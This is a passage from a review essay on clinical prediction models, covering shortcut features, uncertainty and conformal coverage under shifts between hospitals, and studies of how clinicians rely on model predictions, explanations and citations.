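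The assumption that practice doesn't affect the outcome is also doubtful here. Readmission depends on a hospital's discharge policy, and deaths depend on treatment.

### When hospitals admit different patients

Making an embedding invariant across hospitals can remove information that helps predict the outcome. The hospital classifier receives only the embedding, not the outcome. If deaths are twice as common at one hospital, any embedding that predicts death well will also help to identify the hospital, so training will penalize it. In *DISCERN*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that methods that suppress differences between groups of patients can discard information about the disease when the mix of patients changes.

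They also describe a case that poses a problem for expert knowledge. Suppose a memory clinic enrols older people with Alzheimer's disease and younger people without it as controls. Age then predicts the diagnosis very well. So do brain scans and memory tests, partly because both change with age even in healthy people. At a clinic that enrols people differently, the link between age and diagnosis weakens or reverses.

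Zhu and colleagues give a simplified version with exact numbers. Disease and age are each scored +1 or −1. At the original clinic, the two scores match in 90% of the people enrolled, so a rule that calls older people diseased and younger people healthy is wrong 10% of the time. At another clinic they match in only 10%, and the same rule is wrong 90% of the time. Both clinics also have a test result equal to disease + age + random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting age leaves disease plus noise, and a rule based on the sign of this difference is wrong about 2.3% of the time at both clinics.

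Age is an established risk factor for Alzheimer's, so a specialist would surely list it as a known feature. The EYE penalty would then favour the very feature whose relation to the diagnosis depends on whom the clinic enrols. A monotone constraint could be worse, because a clinician's requirement that predicted risk rise with age would exclude the stable rule. That rule subtracts age, so when two people have the same test result, the older one gets the lower prediction.

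Zhu and colleagues' method estimates how enrolment differs between groups of patients and removes that part of the evidence, while still using age to interpret the other measurements. In a simulation in which enrolment reversed, the correction raised the AUC for the hidden disease state from 0.043, which ranks almost everyone backwards, to 0.883. That simulation gave the method the true underlying quantities, which no hospital has. For deaths in intensive care, the AUC was about 0.035 higher than with ordinary training when the model moved between two American databases, in either direction. They call this result exploratory.

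### What each method has to know in advance

The invented hospital, where the storage code always matches the antibiotic, shows how much the methods differ in what they demand.

| Method | What the developer must supply | Result for the storage code |
|---|---|---|
| EYE on known features or concepts | Trustworthy risk factors or concepts that the shortcut doesn't affect | All the weight goes to the antibiotic |
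| Training on marked evidence only | Marks on the relevant part of every case | The code drops out if nobody marks it |
| Balanced sampling against a named shortcut | The name of the shortcut and its value for every case | The antibiotic loses its effect too |
| Invariance across hospitals | Several hospitals where the shortcut behaves differently | The code survives if all of them use the same order form |
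| Correction for enrolment | At least three groups of patients, enrolled differently | No help, because recording changed and enrolment didn't |

Balanced sampling draws equal numbers of infected and uninfected patients, both among those with the box ticked and among those with it empty. This breaks the link between the box and infection. It fails because every patient with a ticked box has had the antibiotic, so the sampling also breaks the link between the antibiotic and infection.

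Invariance training can separate the code from the antibiotic if one of the hospitals has a different form. But then the pooled records include treated patients without the code, so ordinary training would start to favour the antibiotic too. Invariance training matters more when such patients are few.

A hospital that has only its own records and does not suspect the code can therefore use only the expert's list. The list protects it if the code is lost, but not if the antibiotic field is lost. Suppose a new records system leaves that field empty while the pharmacy keeps ticking box B. A treated patient's true risk is still 13%. The model that puts all its weight on the antibiotic now predicts 5%, the even split predicts 8%, and the model that relies on the code still predicts 13%. An infectious-disease specialist can identify which drug raises the risk, but the database staff are more likely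 to know which field is about to change.

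## Do uncertainty statements hold at a new hospital?

A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere also relies on its uncertainty statements, whether calibrated probabilities or conformal prediction sets. The developers checked those statements against the outcomes of other patients, who may differ from the hospital's own. Several recent studies have tested finished models at new hospitals and measured how much of the stated reliability remained.

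### Confident answers that were mostly wrong

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five kinds of model to recognise chronic kidney disease from 24 features, such as blood tests, urine tests and other illnesses. The data came from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. Eniolade used 60 of these patients to calibrate conformal sets with a target coverage of 90%, and 61 to test them. The models then made predictions for 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, 23.7% of whom had the disease.

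Every model had an AUC of 1.00 on the Indian test patients. In Boston the AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.58, close to guessing, and coverage fell sharply.

| Model | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Boston sets with a single answer | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 24% | 100% | 24% |
| Naive Bayes | 98% | 25% | 99% | 25% |
| Support vector machine | 92% | 22% | 94% | 23% |
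| Random forest | 97% | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| XGBoost | 97% | 23% | 47% | 48% |

The combination in the first three rows is dangerous because a conformal set with a single answer signals certainty. A doctor who would order another test on seeing both answers has no reason to when the set contains only "kidney disease" and comes with a 90% guarantee. In Boston, such answers were wrong for about three patients in four.

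The logistic regression gave a single answer for each of the 97 patients and was right for 23, the same as the number who had the disease. It most likely predicted disease for everyone. Its calibration error of 0.76 fits this, since that is the gap between a predicted risk of nearly 100% and the true rate of 24%.

None of the Boston sets listed both answers, but 53% of XGBoost's were empty, which was some warning because an empty set means that the patient fitted neither label well. But Eniolade also scored the models on a readiness checklist that gave points for having many single-answer sets. XGBoost therefore got 2 points out of 16 and the other models got 4, even though XGBoost's single answers were right about twice as often.

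The two groups of patients were so different that these figures don't estimate what would happen in an ordinary move between hospitals. Nearly every kind of shift occurred at once. The disease was much less common in Boston, and the Boston records had no values for seven of the 24 features, including appetite and ankle swelling, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian patients. The label also changed, because in Boston it came from an equation that estimates kidney function from creatinine, age and sex. The models' inputs included creatinine, and so most of the information needed to work out the label, but the models did no better than chance. That suggests a poor match between the datasets as well as a difference between the patients. Eniolade calls the comparison a stress test and notes that the Boston records are a small public sample meant for practising with the database.

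### Chest X-rays from another hospital

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies a more realistic change of hospital. Zhang and colleagues trained two standard image networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a collection released by Stanford. The networks learned to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and pneumothorax (air that has leaked around a lung). Zhang and colleagues then tested them on about 1,800 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system.

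Zhang and colleagues measured calibration by sorting the predictions into 15 bands of similar probability. In each band they took the gap between the average prediction and the share of images that showed the condition, then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more images. For effusion, ResNet's calibration error rose from 0.100 on CheXpert to 0.181 on MIMIC-CXR. For pneumothorax it fell from 0.080 to 0.022. They think this improvement was a coincidence. ResNet had been predicting risks that were too low, and pneumothorax was more common in MIMIC-CXR (5.9% of images against 3.5%), which may have offset the error.

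The ranking of the two networks also changed for pneumothorax. DenseNet had the higher AUC on CheXpert (0.935 to ResNet's 0.914), but ResNet had the higher AUC on MIMIC-CXR (0.836 to 0.810). A hospital that chose by the CheXpert scores would have picked the network that did worse on MIMIC-CXR. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the CheXpert test had only 202 images, about seven of which showed a pneumothorax, and the 95% intervals for the two networks overlap widely on both collections. Zhang and colleagues also used those 202 images to choose the final version of each network, so the CheXpert scores are probably slightly too high.

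Neither network was more reliable overall. On MIMIC-CXR, ResNet was better calibrated for pneumothorax (0.022 against 0.049) and DenseNet for effusion (0.100 against 0.181).

Zhang and colleagues also tried a common repair, temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw score by a constant T before converting it to a probability. They chose T on data from the old hospital, CheXpert, where both networks were too cautious, so every value was below 1 and made the predictions more extreme. For ResNet on effusion, T was 0.746, which raises the predicted risk for a raw score of 1 from 73% to 79%. At the new hospital, MIMIC-CXR, the networks no longer made the same kind of error, and the repair hardly changed the calibration error. But it raised their average confidence in their wrong answers for both conditions, from 0.721 to 0.764 for ResNet on effusion.

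This move changed how common the conditions were, along with the patients, equipment and labelling. When a radiologist's report described a condition as uncertain, Zhang and colleagues counted it as present in training but left the image out of the MIMIC-CXR test.

### Missing measurements in 82 hospitals

Intensive-care units differ in which measurements staff record, and You and colleagues designed a method for this recording shift. They predicted death in hospital from the first day's data, using 106,488 records from 82 American hospitals, and repeated the work on 58,879 patients in six care units of one Boston hospital. The method works as follows:

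1. Divide the hospitals into four separate groups, for training the model, choosing a measurement, calibrating and testing.
2. In the second group, find the measurement whose share of missing values varies most from one hospital to the next. It was urine output in half of the runs on the 82 hospitals and the highest bicarbonate level in the other half.
3. Split the calibration patients into those with and without that measurement, and set a separate conformal threshold for each.

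The 90% guarantee then holds within each of the two groups, provided that the new patients are exchangeable with that group's calibration patients. You and colleagues also worked out what happens when they are not. With one threshold for everybody, the error in a group's average coverage is at most

(difference between the group's scores and everyone's) + (change in the group's scores at the new hospital) + (terms for small samples and ties)

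Separate thresholds remove the first part. They leave the second, which is the part that moving to a new hospital creates.

The table shows how far coverage was from 90% in the worse of the two groups, in percentage points.

| Data | Model | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 hospitals | Logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 82 hospitals | XGBoost | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 82 hospitals | Neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 |
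| Six care units | Logistic regression | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| Six care units | XGBoost | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Six care units | Neural network | 5.8 | 2.9 |

The method had little coverage to restore, because a single threshold already gave overall coverage between 88% and 90%. This differs greatly from the kidney study, probably because these hospitals recorded much the same variables for similar patients. A simpler method, which splits patients into three groups by predicted risk, brought coverage closer to 90% than the first method did in five of the six rows, though it doesn't guarantee coverage for patients whose measurement is missing.

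The gains shrank further when You and colleagues looked at single hospitals. Averaged over 76 of them, separate thresholds brought the worse group only 0.45 points closer to the target for logistic regression and 0.04 for the neural network, and took it 0.23 points further away for XGBoost. For the first two models, most of the shrinkage came from errors that cancel out when hospitals are combined. In an example they constructed, one hospital has 80% coverage for patients with the measurement and 100% for those without it, while another has the reverse. Combined, the two hospitals have the target 90% coverage in both groups, but each is 10 points off in both. A supplier's report of 90% coverage across many hospitals therefore doesn't show that any one of them has 90% coverage.

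### When expert knowledge goes into the inputs

The choice of inputs may affect uncertainty as much as the calibration method does. In *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026) predicted death from sepsis using gene activity in the blood of 936 patients from four separate studies. They trained and calibrated on three studies and tested on the fourth, holding out each study in turn. A logistic regression with 7,660 genes as inputs gave prediction sets that were meant to include the true outcome in 90% of cases but included it in 56% on average. With 50 pathway scores as inputs, each summarising genes that biologists have linked to one process in the body, the figure was 91%.

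This seems to give only limited support for building expert knowledge into a model, for two reasons. First, a model with 50 inputs is less likely to overfit a few hundred patients than one with 7,660, whoever chose the inputs. Second, the pathway model's AUC was only 0.563, so it had little ability to rank patients by risk. Since about 74% of the patients survived, such a model can reach 91% coverage only by listing both outcomes for many of them.

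### Is a fall in coverage a useful alarm?

Critics of conformal prediction in medicine object that its guarantee fails when it is most needed. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee can break when the images or the mix of diagnoses change, and recommends collecting new calibration data at each site. Similar failures have occurred in other tests across datasets. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, every method met its 90% coverage target on eye photographs from the original collection, but one network's coverage fell to between 66% and 77% on another collection.

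Defenders such as Eniolade accept this but argue that an operator who sees coverage drop from 97% to 22% learns at once that the model is being used outside the conditions it was built for.

The best evidence for the defence comes from Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. Their system detected prostate cancer in images of biopsies. To isolate the effect of changing scanners, they trained it on images from one scanner and tested it on 449 biopsies scanned on both that scanner and a new one. The error rates matched the chosen levels on the familiar scanner and exceeded them on the new one. A statistical test needed 49 biopsies to detect the difference. When the laboratory had also changed, the test needed 10 biopsies at one hospital and 12 at another.

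These numbers are small, but Eniolade's operator and Olsson's test both require the correct answers. Without outcomes, a hospital can count how many prediction sets contain a single answer, but not how many contain the correct one.

### How many outcomes, and how long they take

Suppose a hospital follows a batch of patients, counts how many prediction sets miss the true outcome, and raises an alarm if a count that high would occur less than 5% of the time at the promised 90% coverage. With three patients, two misses are enough, because two or more would occur only 2.8% of the time. The table gives the number of known outcomes needed for an 80% chance of raising the alarm. The last two columns convert that number to time for a hospital that makes 100 predictions a month and where 8% of patients catch the infection.

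| True coverage at the new hospital | Outcomes needed | Time, counting all patients | Time, counting infected patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (kidney study) | 3 | 1 day | 11 days |
| 66% (worst eye result) | 19 | 6 days | 10 weeks |
| 80% | about 80 | 3 to 4 weeks | 10 months |
| 84% | about 200 | 2 months | 2 years |

The alarm is quick to detect a collapse, which a hospital might have noticed anyway, but slow to detect a moderate drop. The last column matters because a hospital will usually care most about the patients who become ill. If it calibrates each outcome separately, so that the 90% applies to infected patients too, only infected patients can be used to check whether it holds for them.

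These are minimum times. They assume that the hospital learns the outcome for every patient, or for a random sample, and that it checks only once. If staff test only the patients whom the model flags, the count gives no information about the patients the model cleared. A hospital that repeats the check after each new outcome will get more false alarms, and a stricter rule to prevent them needs more outcomes.

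The delay before each outcome adds to the wait. For biopsies it is short, since a pathologist can read ten slides soon after the scanner arrives, so the alarm that Olsson and colleagues describe is practical. The same is true of X-rays that a radiologist reads anyway. A *C. difficile* test takes days. When the model predicts survival over several years, the alarm can't go off until those years have passed, and every patient seen in the meantime gets a prediction set that nobody has checked.

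### Warnings that don't need outcomes

A hospital can sometimes learn sooner that coverage has fallen, because the sets themselves change visibly. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* reports that when photographs came from different devices, coverage fell from 90% to 84% and the share of single-answer sets fell from 51% to 26%. Staff could have seen the drop in single-answer sets on the first day, without knowing any diagnoses. By the table above, they would have needed about 200 diagnoses to detect the fall in coverage directly.

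Coverage fell far more in the kidney study, yet three of its five models still gave nearly everyone a single answer. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* describes a similar case in pancreatic cancer. Coverage stayed at about 85% against a target of 95%, even after a correction for the change in patients, and nearly all the sets still held one answer. So although wider sets are a reason to worry, coverage can also fall short while the sets stay narrow.

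Comparing the inputs at the old and new sites is another option that needs no outcomes. Lee tried this on the supply-chain data from the pandemic, where eight prediction tasks went through the same shift. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77 in another. Standard tests detected a change in the inputs in all eight tasks, but the size of the change they measured was almost unrelated to the drop in coverage.

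A better predictor was how much a model depended on its most important feature, which Lee measured before the shift. Across 16 tasks, the rank correlation between this dependence and the later fall in coverage was 0.85. The measure worked poorly for random forests and neural networks, and two models that depended heavily on one feature lost little coverage, one of them almost none. In the invented hospital, it couldn't separate the best model from the worst, because the model that uses only the antibiotic and the one that uses only the storage code both depend entirely on one feature.

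Hospitals may also be able to get more use out of a few true outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of true labels with many labels produced by a model. It detects failures sooner than methods that use only one kind of label, but none of its three test cases was clinical.

### Deaths that the average hides

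An alarm based on overall coverage can also miss a serious failure. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, took models that predict death within two years of a lung cancer diagnosis and applied them to a second group of patients, 22.8% of whom died. The system released a patient without human review if the patient's prediction set contained only "survives", and a person reviewed everyone else.

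For the model based on clinical features, the original sets sent every patient to review. Li and colleagues then made a routine correction, shifting all the predicted risks so that their average matched the local death rate. This cut the share of patients who needed review to 42.5%, but the system now released 39% of the patients who died. Overall coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, so the alarm would not have gone off.

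The conformal guarantee is only an average over all patients, so it can hold even when coverage is low among those who die. With a 90% target and 22.8% of patients dying, coverage among those who die can be as low as 1 − 0.1/0.228, or 56%. In the 82-hospital study by You and colleagues, where deaths were rarer, XGBoost's prediction sets covered 89.5% of all patients but only 16.1% of those who died. Calibrating by both outcome and predicted risk raised coverage among those who died to 91%, but 64% of patients then got a set containing both death and survival.

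A hospital that checked the lung cancer patients who died would find coverage of 61% among them. By the 5% rule above, it would need about 13 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting this low coverage. At this death rate, that means following 57 patients for two years. Only 123 of the 211 patients in the study had complete data and a known two-year outcome, so the hospital would have to enrol about 100 to end up with 57.

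Repairing the sets also requires data on patients who died. At a 90% target, a separate threshold for these patients needs at least nine deaths. With fewer, the conformal method has to include "dies" in every set and can release nobody. Li and colleagues calculate that a hospital needs 55 patients with known outcomes to be 90% sure of having nine deaths. Their main test used 31 patients for calibration, which gave too few deaths 77% of the time. In that test, separate thresholds cut the share of dying patients who were released to 1.7%, but mainly by sending 96% of patients to review.

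The patients used for calibration can't also provide a fair test of it, so Li and colleagues had to divide 28 deaths between adjusting the risks, setting the thresholds and checking who was released. Shukla and colleagues found that calibrating on outcomes from the new site brought coverage back near the target whichever inputs they used, so recalibration works where local outcomes exist. If the outcome is measured at two years, the hospital has to collect those outcomes before it can offer its first patient a prediction set with a coverage guarantee.

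## Do clinicians recognise and rely on the more credible model?

A credible model helps patients only if the people treating them use it well. Wang and colleagues predicted in 2018 that doctors would adopt such models more readily, but they did not test this with clinicians. Stress tests and uncertainty statements also help little unless clinicians follow the sound predictions and disregard the unsound ones.

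Researchers who have studied clinicians have measured three outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- Stated trust is what clinicians say about a model in a questionnaire or interview.
- Reliance is what they do with its output, such as changing a diagnosis to match it.
- Better decisions are final choices that match the true diagnosis, or an expert panel's judgement, more often than they would without the model.

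A clinician can trust a model and still overrule it. Relying on the model improves a decision only when the model is right and the clinician would have been wrong.

### Choosing between two prostate models

Vallon and colleagues tested whether clinicians can distinguish a prostate cancer model with monotone constraints on features such as cancer stage from one without them. They trained both on 400 patients, a sample size at which the two kinds of model predict about equally well.

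Six clinicians judged 36 patients each, 216 in all. For each patient, the clinician saw a bar chart from each model, placed side by side in random order. Each chart showed the patient's five most important features and how far each raised or lowered predicted survival, measured by SHAP values. The clinician then chose the better prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), so overall they did no better than chance. Their average confidence was about 2.6 whichever model they chose.

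Clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two models' explanations were further apart. The distance between explanations is the sum of the absolute differences between the models' SHAP values for a patient, and it averaged about 5 units. Each extra unit multiplied the odds of choosing the constrained model by 1.34 (95% confidence interval about 1.03 to 1.76; log-odds coefficient 0.2947, standard error 0.137, p = 0.031). A clinician with an even chance of choosing the constrained model would choose it 57% of the time if the distance were one unit larger.

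Vallon and colleagues take this as first evidence that clinicians can detect the better-aligned model when the two differ enough. The overall figure weakens that interpretation. If preference for the better-aligned model rises with distance but averages just under half, clinicians must have tended to choose the unconstrained model when the charts were more alike, whereas people who couldn't tell the charts apart should have split evenly.

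The researchers also made differences easier to detect by drawing the model pairs from the quarter where the differences were largest. Only one clinician saw each patient, so we don't know whether a colleague would have agreed. The study used one type of chart, and a chart for one patient doesn't show how the prediction would change if that patient's cancer were more advanced. The constraints control that change. The clinicians stated a preference between charts but made no treatment decisions, so the experiment measured something closer to stated trust than reliance.

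### A biased model with its reasons on display

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study in the medical journal JAMA that measured clinicians' decisions. Malcom and Smith describe it for the researchers' university in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read vignettes (short case descriptions based on real patients) and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused the patient's acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, each participant saw nine vignettes, and the researchers randomly assigned 226 people to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

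The explanation was a heat map over the chest X-ray. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without a model. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, reports that the difference between these two drops was not statistically significant.

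The heat maps therefore did little to protect clinicians, even though they pointed to the flaw. Jabbour attributes this to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. That fits Ghassemi and colleagues' argument that doctors tend to read something medically sensible into a heat map. The study didn't test other kinds of explanation, such as a readable list of weights.

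Other studies have found that explanations add little to clinicians' accuracy beyond what predictions alone provide. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when heat maps were added, but the gain from heat maps was not significant. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 patients. Assistance brought their doses slightly closer to an expert panel's, but the difference was not significant.

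*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports the most favourable result. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching melanomas and clearing harmless moles, was 79.9% among the 76 dermatologists with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. The gain was significant, but 20 dermatologists did worse with explanations, compared with 34 who did better.

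### Trust and confidence without better diagnoses

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports interviews with 14 critical-care experts in Australia. They said they valued explanations that were clear, plausible and useful for action. Their trust also depended on the system's accuracy, its fit with their workflow and, as Wang and colleagues expected, its agreement with their own reasoning.

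Clinicians' stated trust in a model can grow without their decisions improving. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians used a tool that let them inspect the basis of its predictions. They rated their trust in it at 5.18 out of 7 and were significantly more confident in their diagnoses with it than without it. Their accuracy did not significantly improve, though a group of 16 is too small to rule out a modest gain.

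Clinicians who recognise the right answer sometimes still follow a wrong one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* had residents classify breast images and recommend what to do next while seeing risk estimates, some of them wrong. In cases where the estimate was wrong but the resident classified the image correctly, residents changed their recommendation to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. A study that measured only how well residents classified the images would have missed this effect.

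Wrong advice can also lower clinicians' accuracy by more than correct advice raises it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists classified 24 cases before and after seeing a model's advice. Their accuracy rose by 3 points on cases where the advice was correct and fell by 7 points where it was wrong. At those rates, a model's advice improves overall accuracy only if it is correct more than about 70% of the time.

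### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Language models can give a different kind of reason, a link to a published source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the system's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

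Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The researchers then measured reliance directly, using only the cases in which the physician and the system disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | Physician judged that a source supported the system's answer | Physician judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
| System right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
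| System wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it. When they thought a source backed the wrong answer, most gave up a correct one. Apparent backing from a source made them more willing to accept good advice and less able to reject bad advice.

Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the support at random, so the table doesn't prove that the citations caused the switching. A physician who already found the system's answer plausible might have been more likely both to see support in a source and to switch, although the instructions asked physicians to judge the two separately. The bottom row also covers only 48 decisions. The average gain may come partly from taking a second look at the question, because every physician answered alone first.

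### Showing how sure the model is

Clinicians who used displayed uncertainty well would rely on a model when its confidence was high and on their own judgment when it was low. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured trust, agreement and accuracy separately. In their study, 28 clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first without help, then with suggestions from a model that was right 81% of the time, then with its probabilities, and finally with marks showing the suspected tumour. All of them went through these stages in the same order.

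Showing a top probability below 90% lowered clinicians' trust in a suggestion by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and their agreement with it by 0.19, compared with showing no probability. Clinicians also took longer over these suggestions. A confidence display should produce this kind of caution. The abstract also states that high confidence scores substantially increased trust, but the measured rise was 0.10 points and not significant (p = 0.169).

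The main finding, that high confidence led to overreliance and lower accuracy, is doubtful for another reason. Rezaeian and colleagues report a 0.015 drop in accuracy with high confidence as significant (p = 0.020) and a much larger drop of 0.087 with low confidence as not significant (p = 0.675). These figures imply standard errors of about 0.006 and 0.21, although the two standard errors for trust are nearly equal. Exchanging the p-values would make both standard errors for accuracy about 0.036. A number was probably misplaced, and until this is corrected, it is unclear which kind of score lowered accuracy. The stages also ran in a fixed order, so practice, fatigue and differences between images could have affected the later results.

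An uncertainty score also can't warn clinicians about a wrong prediction when the score is low. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's prediction and its uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, and some of those predictions had low uncertainty. The study had no comparison group without scores, so it can't show whether the scores reduced reliance on wrong predictions.

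### When the model declines to answer

Kompa and colleagues recommend models that can decline to answer. Simulations of such models usually assume that when the model declines, clinicians decide as they would have without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025).

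The researchers again studied acute respiratory failure, using 45 real cases. Each cause has a standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. Clinicians treated three patients without a model, then six more with one of two versions of the model, assigned at random. In one version, 125 clinicians saw a prediction for every condition. In the other, 134 clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any prediction likely to do harm. The researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction and a few right ones, so the model deferred far more accurately than a real one could.

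The table covers only the conditions on which the model was mostly wrong.

| Outcome | No model | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when the patient didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the model deferred to clinicians instead of answering, they no longer gave extra unnecessary treatments, but they still missed about 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than when they worked without a model. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating these patients may be more harmful than overtreating them.

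One possible reason is that clinicians take silence to mean the condition is absent, even though everyone in this group had to confirm beforehand that it didn't. Another is that the predictions still on screen draw attention to the other conditions. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed treatments only 2 points more often than at baseline, compared with 13 points for those who hadn't. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

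The evidence on missed treatments is stronger than the evidence on overall accuracy. The difference between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant, and the researchers compared each version with the baseline but did not compare the two versions with each other. The baseline cases also always came first. Still, the experiment measured treatment choices directly, and it shows that withholding a prediction can itself change them.

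### One recommendation or several

A conformal prediction set often lists several answers, and a clinician still has to choose one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use such a set is not well defined, and that researchers don't clearly understand how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested lists of treatment options that had no coverage guarantee. The model estimates the risk of death under twelve combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. On the records of 6,928 patients, it seemed to improve on the original doctors' decisions, but that advantage disappeared in several groups of complex cases. The experiment used six complex cases, for which the advice was often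 poor.

The researchers randomly assigned 228 critical-care physicians to see the single treatment with the lowest predicted risk, two or three low-risk options to consider, or one to three high-risk options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice. A panel of five sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment in advance.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
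|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the advice formats was significantly better than giving no advice. The single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077) and was significantly better than listing options to avoid. The researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to protect physicians from the model's mistakes, but the results went the other way. Several physicians who saw options to consider complained that the alternatives were confusing or conflicting, and a prediction set with two answers could provoke the same complaint.

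Sivaraman and colleagues also measured reliance. Physicians who saw one recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, while physicians without advice chose the same plan in 8.0%. The increase was not significantly larger for good recommendations than for poor ones, so physicians didn't reliably recognise good advice. They were good at adjusting poor advice, often moving to a neighbouring treatment, such as one with slightly more fluid or a lower drug dose. Those treatments were far more likely to be optimal than ones further from the recommendation.

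Physicians did best with a recommendation that was optimal less than a third of the time. Seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them were in the group with a single recommendation. If that is how the advice helped, it didn't have to be credible to be useful.
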